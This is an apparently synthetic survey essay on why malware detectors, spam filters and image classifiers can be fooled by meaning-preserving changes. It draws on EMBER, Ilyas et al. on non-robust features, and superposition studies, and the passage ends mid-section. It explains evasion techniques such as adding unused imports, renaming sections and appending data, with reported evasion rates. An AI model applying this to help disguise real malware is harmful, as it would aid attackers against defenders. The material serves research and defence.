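# The gap between human judgement of meaning and the statistical features classifiers use, and how adversaries exploit it

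## What a classifier measures and what a person judges

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as harmful and harmless files or junk and wanted mail. Security companies and mail providers depend on classifiers because far more files and messages arrive than people could inspect. Most classifiers learn from examples. Engineers collect many labelled inputs, and a learning algorithm finds measurable properties, called features, that occur more often with one label than the other. A person doing the same job asks what the program does or what the sender wants. The semantic gap is the mismatch between what the classifier measures and what the person means by the label. It matters more in security than in most fields because attackers have a reason to look for it. The author of a piece of malware (harmful software) may be able to change the classifier's verdict by editing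 the file in a way that alters its features but not its behaviour.

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016), an article on why learned classifiers are hard to understand, uses the example of an advance-fee scam email, in which a stranger promises a fortune but first asks for a small payment. Anyone who has seen one before recognizes the story within a line or two and infers that the writer means to deceive. The spam filter instead adds up the weights of the words in the email, using a weight for each word learned from old mail. "Please" and "money" push the total towards spam. They would do the same in a charity's appeal, where only the other words could bring the total back down. The person and the filter may well both classify the scam as spam, which makes it easy to miss that they used unrelated methods.

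Burrell distinguishes three reasons why such a mechanism can be opaque. A company or state may keep it secret, the people it affects may be unable to read code, or the opacity may come from a mismatch between machine learning's optimisation over a great many dimensions and the way people interpret things. Disclosure removes secrecy and education helps people read code, but neither does much about the mismatch. If the filter's owner published everything, the code would be short. It would look up the weights, add them and compare the total with a threshold. Everything specific to spam is in the weights, which no person chose. The algorithm set them jointly to reduce errors on the training mail, so the weight on "please" reflects which other words appeared with it rather than anyone's theory of fraud. An outsider could check every addition and still not have the kind of reason one person would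 give another. A list of word weights is also about the easiest case, since many newer models have no single weight per word to publish.

Sommer and Paxson (2010) had already described a version of this problem in network security. In *Outside the Closed World*, they asked why working intrusion detection systems, which monitor network traffic for attacks, rarely used machine learning. One reason they gave was a "semantic gap" between the detector's output and something an operator can act on. A detector trained on normal traffic flags whatever deviates from it, but the operator needs to know whether the deviation is, for example, an attack or a new backup server. The answer depends partly on local policy, since a bank may forbid traffic that a university tolerates. Malware researchers later extended the term to the input side, to cover the difference between how a dataset describes a program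 and how an analyst would, and some have tried relabelling the data by behaviour. The wider sense, covering both input and output, is the useful one here.

### From a Windows program to a score

EMBER, a public dataset for static analysis (examining files without running them), is the clearest example of how a classifier gets from a file to a verdict. Anderson and Roth (2018) released features from 1.1 million Windows programs, along with the code that extracts them. Researchers still use the dataset. *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection* (2026), for example, bases its experiments on an enriched version of the 2018 edition.

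Anderson and Roth list the features extracted from one 33,334-byte file. Its headers (the standard fields at the front of a Windows program) specify a 32-bit Intel machine and a timestamp in April 2013, and show no digital signature. The file imports 41 functions from libraries, including GetTickCount. It contains 170 strings, or runs of printable characters, with an average length of about eight characters, and 3,818 bytes with the value zero.

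Reducing a program to these features discards much of the information in it. Byte counts ignore order, so shuffling a program's bytes would leave the counts unchanged but probably break the program. The list of imports contains the names of functions the program can call, but not whether, when or why it calls them. For example, GetTickCount returns the time since Windows started. A game might use it to pace an animation, and malware might use it to detect that an analyst is stepping through the code. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021) lists the string features as the number of strings, their average length, a tally of their characters and the entropy of those characters. Entropy measures how unpredictable data are, from 0 to 8 bits per byte, and compressed or encrypted data come close to 8. Malware authors often compress their programs, so entropy helps a detector,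 but makers of ordinary installers often compress theirs too.

The next step turns these raw features into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Function names cannot go into it directly, so Anderson and Roth use the "hashing trick", in which a fixed formula assigns each pairing of library and function to one of 1,024 slots. Windows has many more functions than that, so unrelated functions share slots. Byte counts become proportions. The vector in the 2018 edition has 2,381 entries, and *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* (2025) lists some of them: 256 for byte counts, 256 for byte values paired with local entropy, 104 for strings and 62 for headers. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) raised the total to 2,568, with searches for 76 string patterns, details of any signing certificate and 88 entries for errors and warnings that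 come up while software parses the file.

The standard EMBER model is a large set of decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about entries in the vector. The model adds the trees' outputs to get a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict, which no longer shows the degree of suspicion. With the threshold set so that 1% of harmless files raised a false alarm, the model that Joyce and colleagues trained flagged 94.48% of malicious files (its recall).

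The features work on ordinary data, but their connection to malice is less clear. Anderson and Roth point out that the names of a program's sections (its blocks of code and data) are merely conventional and arbitrary to the Windows loader. Yet *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* lists "legitimate section names" among the reasons for a low malware score, along with normal entropy and reasonable imports. Joyce and colleagues had no PDF-specific features, so for PDF documents they gave the model only general features such as size, entropy, byte counts and string patterns, none of which describe what a document does when someone opens it. A randomly chosen malicious PDF still outscored a randomly chosen harmless one 99.1% of the time.

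A detector that takes in raw bytes, with no hand-made features, has the same problem. It keeps the order of the bytes, but it still has to infer behaviour from whatever patterns separated the training labels. Anderson and Roth found that MalConv, a neural network of this type, did worse than their tree-based model.

Even a trained analyst takes a long time to decide whether a program is malicious, so nobody labels a million programs by hand. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products flagged it, and harmless if none did after a rescan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. The model therefore learns to predict the verdicts of other detectors rather than an analyst's judgement. All of the roughly 70 products initially missed 6,315 files that enough of them later flagged as malicious. On those files, the share of malicious-harmless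 pairs that the model ranked in the wrong order rose from about 0.3% to 4.6%. (Their preferred measure, based on precision and recall, fell much further, but it also falls when malicious files are rare, and here they made up about 2% of the test instead of half.) Nobody established that anyone had disguised these files on purpose, but the features were least informative on files that the antivirus products had also missed at first.

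The Adobe Malware Classifier, an older tool, may have learned to detect something other than malware. It used seven features, including the number of sections and the size of the resources. Its harmless training files came largely from Windows itself, so critics suspected that it had learned to tell Windows components from everything else. When Anderson and Roth ran it on their own test files, it raised a huge number of false alarms and caught little malware, as one would expect if the critics were right.

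### From a message to a score

A classifier receives an email as a series of character codes, while a reader sees the shapes that a screen draws from them. The codes don't record how the characters look. For example, the Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic letter "а" look the same but have different codes.

Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words in a simple filter and often fragments of words in a language model. The simple filter typically drops capitals and word endings and counts how often each word on a fixed list appears, so it loses word order and any word not on the list. "The bank pays the client first" and "the client pays the bank first" produce the same counts, though an advance-fee scam depends on who pays first. Senders of spam have long inserted stray characters into words that would give them away. *A Suffix Tree Approach To Email Filtering* explains that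 a keyword filter then treats the result as an unknown word. The paper proposes matching sequences of characters instead, so that the unbroken pieces of the word still count. The information a filter loses therefore depends partly on which features its designers chose.

A language model keeps the order of its tokens and converts each into a long list of numbers, so it can tell the two bank sentences apart. Only testing can show whether its score depends on the difference.

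The last step, turning numbers into a verdict, can also produce a result that doesn't fit the message's story. In 2003 a user of SpamBayes, a filter that learns from its owner's mail, complained to the developers that it had rated a Nigerian scam as legitimate. The clues behind the verdict did not include "Nigeria", "petroleum" or "million", although "million" appeared five times. Meyer (2003), in *Nigerian mystery*, pasted the text into a message to himself and got a score of 55%, presumably because signs that the mail came from him had diluted the text. This is one anecdote about one email, but no human reader would have found the same text more honest because it came from a different address.

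### Changes that keep the meaning

Let *z* be a real object, such as a working program or a readable message. The set of all such objects is the problem space. Extraction software, written φ, turns *z* into a vector φ(*z*), and the set of vectors the classifier can receive is the feature space. The model *h* scores the vector, and the classifier labels *z* "malicious" when *h*(φ(*z*)) reaches a threshold *t*. A person's semantic judgement, *m*(*z*), depends on what *z* does or means and does not use φ.

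Extraction can fail to match *m* in two ways. It may give two objects with different meanings the same vector, as a word-counting filter does with the bank sentences, and then no model that uses only that vector can separate them. It may also give two objects with the same meaning different vectors, which lets an attacker change the vector without changing the meaning.

A meaning-preserving change turns *z* into a new object *z′* with *m*(*z′*) = *m*(*z*): the program behaves as it did, or the message has the same sense to its reader. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier gets it wrong. For malware this means that *z′* is still malicious while *h*(φ(*z′*)) falls below *t*. Evasion is the use of adversarial examples against a detector that is already trained. (Tampering with the training data is a separate attack, known as poisoning.)

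An attacker has to deliver a file or a message, so they cannot set its features freely. Many combinations of feature values correspond to no working program. Features also change together, so adding data to the end of a file changes its size, its byte proportions and usually its entropy. Spam is similarly constrained because, according to the survey *spam filtering*, it needs a payload that the recipient acts on. The sender cannot remove this payload without defeating the purpose of the message, and the survey notes that this may help the filter.

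Adversarial examples are often described as changes too small to notice, which comes from research on images and fits security rather badly. Some changes to text are invisible, such as a lookalike letter or a zero-width character. Others are easy to see but don't affect the meaning, such as a misspelling or a polite sentence at the end. Visibility hardly matters for programs, because users don't look at bytes. A file could double in size and users wouldn't mind as long as it did the same thing.

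How much to believe an experiment that claims to have preserved meaning depends on how well that claim can be checked. Comparing the text on screen is enough to confirm that a change is invisible, but judging whether a visible change is irrelevant requires readers, who can disagree. For programs, the usual check is to run both versions. This covers only the behaviour that occurs during the run, and no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave alike.

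### What an attacker may know

An attacker with full knowledge has the features, the trained model and the threshold. Attackers normally have this knowledge of the EMBER models, because the extraction code and trained classifiers are public. They can score any number of candidate modifications in private and, for many kinds of model, calculate which features to change.

An attacker who knows only a detector's features has more work to do. They can train a substitute model on similar data and hope that whatever evades the substitute also evades the target. Some developers have tried to keep even the features secret. PE-Miner, an early malware detector, used 189 features, and Anderson and Roth report that its makers never disclosed many of them and put some under a non-disclosure agreement. This is Burrell's first form of opacity, used as a defence. It prevents outside researchers from examining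 the detector, and it probably protects less than it seems to, because so many detectors use the same published kinds of feature.

An attacker with the least information sees only the classifier's verdicts. For example, VirusTotal, a service that runs files past about 70 antivirus products, reports a category such as "malicious" and a threat name from each product. Without a score, an attacker whose file is still flagged cannot tell whether the last change helped. Verdicts also go out of date, as happened with the 6,315 files that every product missed at first.

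None of these attackers has to understand the detector in the sense that troubled Burrell. They only need a change that moves the score across the threshold, for whatever reason. How often a defender should expect them to find one depends on the access they are assumed to have. Recall measured against an attacker with full knowledge of the detector is close to a worst case if the attack is strong. If the attacker sees only the detector's outputs, recall depends heavily on how many queries the test allowed, so two such figures are hard to compare unless both tests allowed the same number.

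## Why a meaningless change can alter a prediction

Suppose a malware detector works like Burrell's spam filter, by adding up weights, and gives a malicious file a score of +2. The score is the natural logarithm of the odds that the file is malicious, so +2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1, or a probability of 0.88. The file's author adds twenty imported functions that the program never calls, so its behaviour stays the same. Each function appeared slightly more often in harmless training files, so each has a weight of −0.2. Adding one lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.86. Adding all twenty lowers the score by 4, to −2, which is a probability of 0.12.

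The learning algorithm set those weights correctly for its training data. Ordinary programmers import functions in order to use them, so the imports were real evidence of an ordinary program. The attacker picked them for their weights, which nobody in the training data had done. If the detector flags files at a probability of 0.5 or more, eleven of the imports would have been enough to evade it.

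### Adding up small changes

The same arithmetic works when every feature changes slightly instead of a few changing completely. Let a file have features *x*₁ to *x*ₙ with weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, and let an attacker change each feature by at most ε. The score moves furthest if they lower every feature that has a positive weight and raise every feature that has a negative one, each by the full ε. The total movement is then

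ε × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|).

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a linear model with enough inputs can have adversarial examples even if the change to each input is tiny. The limit ε on each change stays the same however many features there are, but the sum of the weights' magnitudes grows with every feature added.

In an invented example, a linear model takes a vector of 2,381 entries, the same length as EMBER's, and every weight is 0.05 or −0.05. The weights' absolute values sum to about 119, so changing each entry by 0.017 in the direction that lowers the score is enough to bring a score of +2 down to zero. If the attacker chose each direction at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.041, some 49 times less. A classifier can therefore cope well with random noise and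 still be easy to attack.

A large change in the score is only a problem if the right answer stays the same. According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, in the simple case where both the classifier and the true rule are linear, adversarial examples exist if the input is further from the true boundary than from the classifier's boundary. A file that is clearly malicious to an analyst can still be a borderline case for the model.

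Goodfellow and colleagues thought that linearity was also the primary cause of the weakness in neural networks. Earlier researchers had attributed it to the networks' non-linearity, or to overfitting (learning accidents of the training set). Their main evidence was an attack that treats the network as linear. It calculates how the error changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel one small step in the direction that increases it. In the best-known case, a network labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change that people cannot see. Buckner (2020) reproduces this example in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*.

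The attack works, but the explanation has held up less well for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation's assumption that a network behaves linearly close to a given input. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and if the assumption were right, an image and its adversarial version would normally lie on the same piece. The tests found that they lay on different pieces, and that the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) add in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that some adversarial examples violate local linearity and that less linear classifiers are not more robust.

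For a linear scorer, though, the bound is exact. It doesn't explain where the weights come from, since it would apply equally to weights chosen at random.

### Features that predict the label but are easy to reverse

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the weights belong to features that really do predict the label, but that an attacker can easily reverse. Let the label *y* be +1 for malicious and −1 for harmless. A feature *f* turns an input *x* into a number, scaled so that it averages zero over the data and has a variance of one. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, that is, if

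E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

where E stands for the average over the data. Now let Δ(*x*) be the set of changes that the attacker may make to *x*. The feature is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label on average after the worst allowed change to each input:

E[min over δ in Δ(*x*) of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label on unaltered inputs. But when an attacker makes the most damaging change allowed to each input, the feature's average correlation with the correct label falls below zero, so the attacker can turn it into evidence for the wrong answer.

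Section names in Windows programs are a convenient example because the loader ignores them. Suppose a feature *f* is +1 for a file with unusual section names and −1 for a file with conventional ones, and matches the label for 80% of malicious files and 80% of harmless ones. With equal numbers of each, its average agreement with the label is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the feature is very useful. If every malware author then switches to conventional names, the agreement on malicious files falls to −1. The harmless files are unchanged and still average 0.6, so the overall average falls to −0.2. The detector would then be more accurate if it ignored the feature or reversed its sign.

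Standard training does not penalise such a feature, because it only reduces errors on the training data and ignores the second average. It may even favour fragile features, as an example from Ilyas and colleagues suggests. In their example, the measurements for two classes follow bell curves. If the measurements are independent, the best classifier weights each by the distance of the class averages from the midpoint, divided by the variance. Suppose one measurement averages +1 and −1 in the two classes with a variance of 1, while another averages +0.1 and −0.1 with a variance of 0.0025. The second separates the classes better, because its averages are two standard deviations from the midpoint instead of one. Its weight is 40, while the first measurement's weight is 1. A change of 0.1 in the first measurement moves the score by 0.1, but the same change in the second moves it by 4, so the better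 predictor on ordinary data is also much easier to overturn.

To test whether real classifiers depend on such features, Ilyas and colleagues built altered training sets from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features. They started with a network that they had made robust by adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. For each training photograph, they picked another at random and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to the original. They then gave the adjusted image the original's label. Anything left over from the random photograph was unrelated to that label, so in theory only the features that the robust network used could still predict it. They trained a new network on these images without adversarial training. As a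 control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

The table gives each network's accuracy on CIFAR-10's test photographs. Attack size is the Euclidean length of the change across all pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training images and method | No attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
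| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Images matched to the robust network, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Images matched to an ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the smaller attack from about 4% to 48%, which is strong evidence that the vulnerability comes partly from the data. However, the network trained on stripped images was still much weaker than the adversarially trained one, and critics have emphasised this difference.

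In the other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class for each photograph, made a small adversarial change so that an ordinary network assigned the photograph to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the results look like slightly noisy photographs with the wrong labels. When the wrong classes were chosen at random, a new network trained only on these photographs correctly classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10's unaltered test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. The same procedure gave 87.9% on a version of ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, with nine broad classes.

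In a harder version of the experiment, the researchers chose the wrong class by a fixed rule, so all the dogs might be labelled as frogs, for example. A network that learned from what people can see would call every dog in the test set a frog and get almost nothing right, but the accuracies were 43.7% and 64.4%. The fixed rule matters because, when the wrong class is chosen at random, a little visible information about that class may leak into the altered images. With the fixed rule, any such information is set against a whole visible object that points to the wrong answer.

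These results are hard to reconcile with explanations based on overfitting. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) had suggested that the boundary between classes extends beyond the region where the data lie and can tilt so that it passes close to the data. If adversarial changes exploited only this accidental tilting, a network trained on them should not have learned to recognize ordinary photographs.

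The same idea explains why an attack made for one model often works on another, which an attacker with a substitute model depends on. Two models trained on similar data tend to find the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled photographs, and the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by attacks on the original network.

### What the fragile features are

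In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object that predicting a label is too weak a test of whether a feature is real. A meaningless mark stamped on every training photograph of a cat would predict "cat" perfectly. They think a real feature should also help a network that learns in some other way, so they trained networks on the altered image sets by three methods that don't use labels: recognizing two modified copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then trained a simple linear classifier to predict the labels from what each network had learned.

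Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy on unaltered images, and took the worst result across these methods and ordinary labelled training. On CIFAR-10, the robust features scored 0.791 and the non-robust ones 0.307. Ilyas and colleagues had found the two kinds almost equally useful with labelled training alone, so this is a steep drop for the non-robust features. Their score is still better than guessing, which would give a little over 0.1 if the method did well on unaltered images. Attacks also transferred badly between networks trained by different methods, even when the networks had the same design.

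This objection matters less than it might seem for malware detectors and spam filters. They normally learn from labels, so both they and an attacker's substitute model will pick up features that only labelled training finds. Li and colleagues do weaken the claim that these features reflect something deep about the world. They also found that the stripped training set was less protective than it had looked. When they used it to train a network without labels, by matching copies of images, the network classified only 0.23% of the test images correctly under a strong modern attack.

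Buckner asks whether features that people cannot perceive are real properties of objects or products of the method, like lens flare in a photograph. Lens flare can also help with prediction, since it indicates a bright light near the camera's view. He notes that testing on data held back from training, the usual check in machine learning, cannot settle this question. He also describes experiments by Zhou and Firestone in which people saw nonsense images that networks had confidently labelled, and guessed the labels well above chance. Human and machine perception may therefore overlap more than the panda example suggests.

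Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, found some overlap between non-robust features and meaningful patterns. They suspected that many non-robust features are small pieces of these patterns, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. If so, a network trained only on relabelled photographs should do better than chance on test images that contain mainly robust features. On CIFAR-10, it usually classified 21% to 23% of such images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In the stricter version, where visible objects pointed to the wrong class, it got 11% to 14% right. This is only slightly better than chance, but without any overlap it should have been worse than chance. At least some non-robust features are therefore connected to things people would recognize.

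Not every adversarial example uses a feature of the data. Preetum Nakkiran built some that do not, in a reply to Ilyas and colleagues. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common such examples are. They trained four more copies of the target network, identical except for the random numbers used at the start, and showed them images that fooled the original. If the copies' predictions also moved towards the wrong class, the attack had probably changed something that any such network learns from the data. If the predictions hardly moved, the attack had probably exploited a weakness specific to the original network's weights, which Crawford and colleagues call an "adversarial bug".

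They scored each attack by how far it moved the copies' predictions, as a fraction of the usual difference between unaltered images of the two classes. For a network with ordinary training, the scores depended heavily on how much the attacker could change each pixel. At one brightness level out of 255, 64.3% of the successful attacks scored below 0.10, so most were close to being bugs. The share fell to 39.6% at three levels and 0.2% at eight. There is no sharp line between the two kinds of attack, and the method assumes that networks with different random starts learn the same features. But an attacker who can make larger changes evidently alters features that other networks share.

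Two further checks support the distinction. Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment and got accuracies of 62.0% with random classes and 33.4% with the fixed rule, in line with the original. When they used attacks designed not to affect the copies, the accuracies fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, so the networks had learned almost nothing. They also applied small random crops, rotations and colour changes to the attacked images. About 95% of the ordinary attacks still worked, while about 86% of the non-transferring ones failed and the network classified the images correctly again.

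An attacker who has the detector itself can use any bug in it, but one who has only a substitute needs an attack that works on both models, so must rely mostly on features they share. Retraining the detector from a different random start might therefore remove the bugs an attacker has found, but would probably leave the shared features much as they were.

### More features than dimensions

Another explanation, superposition, concerns how a network stores what it has learned. The network computes internal features from its input, such as the presence of fur, and represents each as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 20 dimensions can have only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If it stores 100 features, some of the directions must overlap, so activating one feature partly activates or suppresses others.

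If *a*ⱼ is the true strength of feature *j* and **v**ⱼ is its direction, with a length of one, the network reads the feature as

*a*ⱼ + Σ *a*ᵢ (**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ), summed over every other feature *i*.

The interference is the sum of the contributions from overlapping features. Suppose a feature is active at strength 1 and twenty others each overlap with it by −0.1. If one of the twenty is also active at strength 1, the reading falls to 0.9, which does little harm. If all twenty are active, it falls to −1. The twenty imports added up in the same way, but here the addition happens inside the network. Ordinary inputs rarely activate so many of these features together, so the overlap usually does little harm, but an attacker can search for an input that activates many of them at once.

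Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea first in toy networks. Each network was trained to compress 100 numbers into 20 and then reconstruct the originals. Such a network can store more features when most of its inputs are zero most of the time, so Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing how often the inputs were zero. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to attack, apart from a dip where features pair off in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse effect by using adversarial training to make the networks more robust, and found that it reduced the number of features stored per dimension.

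In ResNet18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test whether greater robustness comes with less superposition, but not whether reducing superposition makes the network more robust. Nobody can set the amount of superposition in a real network, or even measure it directly. They used versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths. On each version they trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break a layer's outputs into many features, only a few of them active at once. The more robust the version, the more accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct its outputs. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they cannot think of another cause. But the account of Ilyas and colleagues offers one, since a network that no longer uses non-robust features has fewer features for the autoencoder to reconstruct.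 The result fits the superposition account, but it does not show that superposition made the original network vulnerable.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used a toy task in which each input contains several numbers as evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. This let them check whether an attack had left the correct answer unchanged. With as many internal dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction that the overlaps predicted. The cosine similarity between the actual and predicted directions, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30.

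The toy task also gives a possible reason why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random seeds arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks on one worked on another. Strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks then transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then tested real image classifiers, inserting a narrow layer just before the output. They compared each attack's effect on the classes it wasn't aimed at with the effect predicted from the overlaps. With 2 dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the correlation was 0.89. With 10 dimensions it was only 0.16. But the narrow layer also cut ordinary accuracy from about 89% to 59%, so the theory's predictions were best for a network that few people would want to use. Stronger weight decay, a common setting that keeps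 weights small, had a similar effect without an inserted layer. It reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and the linear scorer shows that it isn't necessary. The scorer has no hidden layer where features could overlap, yet twenty imports still reverse its classification. The superposition account also seems compatible with non-robust features. A property of the data may be useful whatever the network does with it, and an attacker may find it easier or harder to reverse depending on which other features share its directions. Superposition seems less likely to be the single main cause, a possibility that Gorton and Lewis take seriously, at least until someone can reduce it in a full-sized network and show that the attacks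 then fail.

### Features that come from how the data were collected

A detector can also fail without an attacker if it relies on spurious features, which correlate with the label only because of how the training data was gathered. Critics of the Adobe classifier suspected that it relied on such features. In the notation above, a spurious feature *f* has E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] well above zero on the training data but close to zero on the files the detector classifies in use.

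It is more useful here to separate such artifacts from non-robust features, although Springer and colleagues count them as one type. A feature is non-robust if an allowed change can reverse it, and spurious if its link to the label disappears when the data come from elsewhere. Suppose all the harmless training files carry one company's digital signature. An attacker may be unable to exploit the signature because it is hard to forge, but the detector will still misjudge harmless programs from everyone else. Section names might be non-robust without being spurious, because their link to malice could hold in every collection until malware authors change them. Anyone can edit a timestamp, so it could easily be both if the malware in a collection is newer than the harmless files.

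The usual way of testing a classifier misses spurious features. Engineers train on part of their data and measure accuracy on the rest. If all the harmless training files came from one source, the harmless test files did too, and a spurious feature that works on the first set also works on the second. Finding such a feature requires testing on files collected in another way, as when Anderson and Roth ran the Adobe tool on their own test set.

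This also limits what we can conclude from the relabelling experiment. CIFAR-10's training and test photographs come from the same collection, so a feature that carries over from one to the other could still be an accident of how the collection was made. The results of Springer and colleagues suggest that some of the non-robust features are not just accidents of this kind, but nobody has worked out what proportion.

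### Meaningful changes that leave the score alone

Research on adversarial examples is mostly about classifiers whose scores change when the meaning of the input doesn't. A classifier can also give almost the same score after the meaning has changed. In the notation of the previous section, *m*(*z′*) then differs from *m*(*z*), but *h*(φ(*z′*)) is almost the same as *h*(φ(*z*)).

Sometimes the information is lost before it reaches the model, as when a filter counts the words in the two bank sentences. In other cases the vector changes, but in a direction that does not affect the score. A linear scorer's output depends only on the weighted total of the features, so changes whose weighted effects cancel leave the score the same. With 2,381 features, these changes form a space of 2,380 dimensions. Many of them do not correspond to any possible file, but nothing in training ensures that the rest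 are unimportant to people.

Neural networks have the same weakness, as the control images in the stripping experiment illustrate. Ilyas and colleagues adjusted a random photograph until an ordinary network's last internal layer responded to it as it did to a different photograph. To people, the result still tended to look like the first photograph. The network's internal descriptions of a ship picture and a dog picture could therefore be nearly identical. Buckner describes a more extreme case, in which networks confidently assign nonsense images to familiar categories. These images can lack everything a person would look for while hardly lowering the networks' confidence.

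Both failures can occur in one classifier, because both come from a misplaced boundary. If an input is closer to the model's boundary than to the true one, a small change can reverse the prediction without changing the meaning. When the true boundary is closer, a small change can reverse the meaning while the prediction stays the same. An attacker can exploit this second case by starting from something harmless that the classifier already accepts. For example, replacing only the account number in a copy of a genuine invoice can redirect the payment, but nearly all the words stay the same, so the score from a filter that depends on them will probably change little.

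Standard robustness tests apply only changes that should make no difference, so they don't detect when a classifier fails to respond to changes that matter. A detector that flagged every file would pass them all. Testing for this failure requires pairs of inputs that are similar in the features the classifier uses but have different correct labels.

### From images to files and text

Almost all of these experiments used images, in which every pixel can change slightly and independently of the rest. Files and messages are different, because a program either imports a function or does not, and a word can't be increased by 0.017 as a pixel value can.

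The linear argument needs only a small correction. The attacker adds up the weights of the features they can change, instead of multiplying every weight by ε. Suppose they can add imports but cannot safely remove any. The lowest score they can reach is then the original score plus all the negative weights among the imports they can add. If they can make only *k* additions, they use the *k* most negative weights. Suspicious imports that the program needs still raise the score. The result is only approximate for a real file because its features change together.

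The standard EMBER model uses decision trees. Each tree tests whether feature values are above set thresholds, so its output jumps only when a value crosses a threshold and otherwise stays the same. Many small changes may therefore have no effect, but a single change may have a large effect if it crosses a threshold that many trees use. An attacker has no slope to follow but can still try changes and keep the ones that lower the score.

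The definition of a non-robust feature also applies to files and messages, because Ilyas and colleagues left the set of allowed changes Δ(*x*) open, and it can contain every meaning-preserving change. The percentages from their experiments don't apply, because their method adjusts pixels freely until a network responds in the desired way. The same procedure applied to EMBER's vector could easily produce a list of numbers that no working program has. Non-robust features in files and messages can also be comprehensible, unlike those Ilyas and colleagues describe in images. An analyst can read a section name and know that it has no effect on what the program does.

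Spurious features are probably a bigger problem in security than in photograph collections, because harmful and harmless examples often come from different places. Superposition can't explain failures in linear filters or decision trees, which have no internal directions for features to share, although EMBER's hashing trick causes a similar overlap at the input. It is a more plausible explanation for failures in language models. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B, an openly available model, has 4,096 dimensions in its main internal pathway and a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens, so overlap is unavoidable. But their attacks were on synthetic data and image classifiers, and whether the same interference explains a language model's mistakes about an email remains to be tested.

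## Malware detectors and changes that leave a program's behaviour intact

A Windows program file contains a lot of material that never runs. It opens with a header left over from DOS, Microsoft's operating system of the 1980s, and Windows now needs only two values from it. Compilers often leave unused space between functions, and extra data can sit at the end of the file without changing what the program does. The author can usually change section names and timestamps too. An attacker can therefore edit these parts of the file without touching the malicious code. Scripts also have comments, which the computer skips but a language model processes.

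Malware detectors measure many features that can change without affecting a program's behaviour. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used several tools that alter malware automatically, for example by adding data, renaming sections or changing header fields. Each of these edits changes something that EMBER measures. The tools produced two sets totalling 77,943 altered programs, with evasion rates of 98.35% and 92.20% against a standard EMBER model. These rates probably overstate how well the tools work, because the model had flagged only 42.1% and 73.4% of the files in the source collections, and the dataset includes files that it missed from the start.

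Adding features to a program is much safer than removing them, since a program that loses an import it needs will probably fail. The attacker therefore leaves the suspicious features in place and tries to outweigh them by adding others.

### What makes an attack realistic

In much early research, researchers changed some numbers in a malware file's feature vector rather than the file itself, confirmed that the classifier's verdict changed, and assumed that somebody could build a program to match. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four conditions for an attack on real objects. These conditions make it easier to compare experiments that otherwise have little in common.

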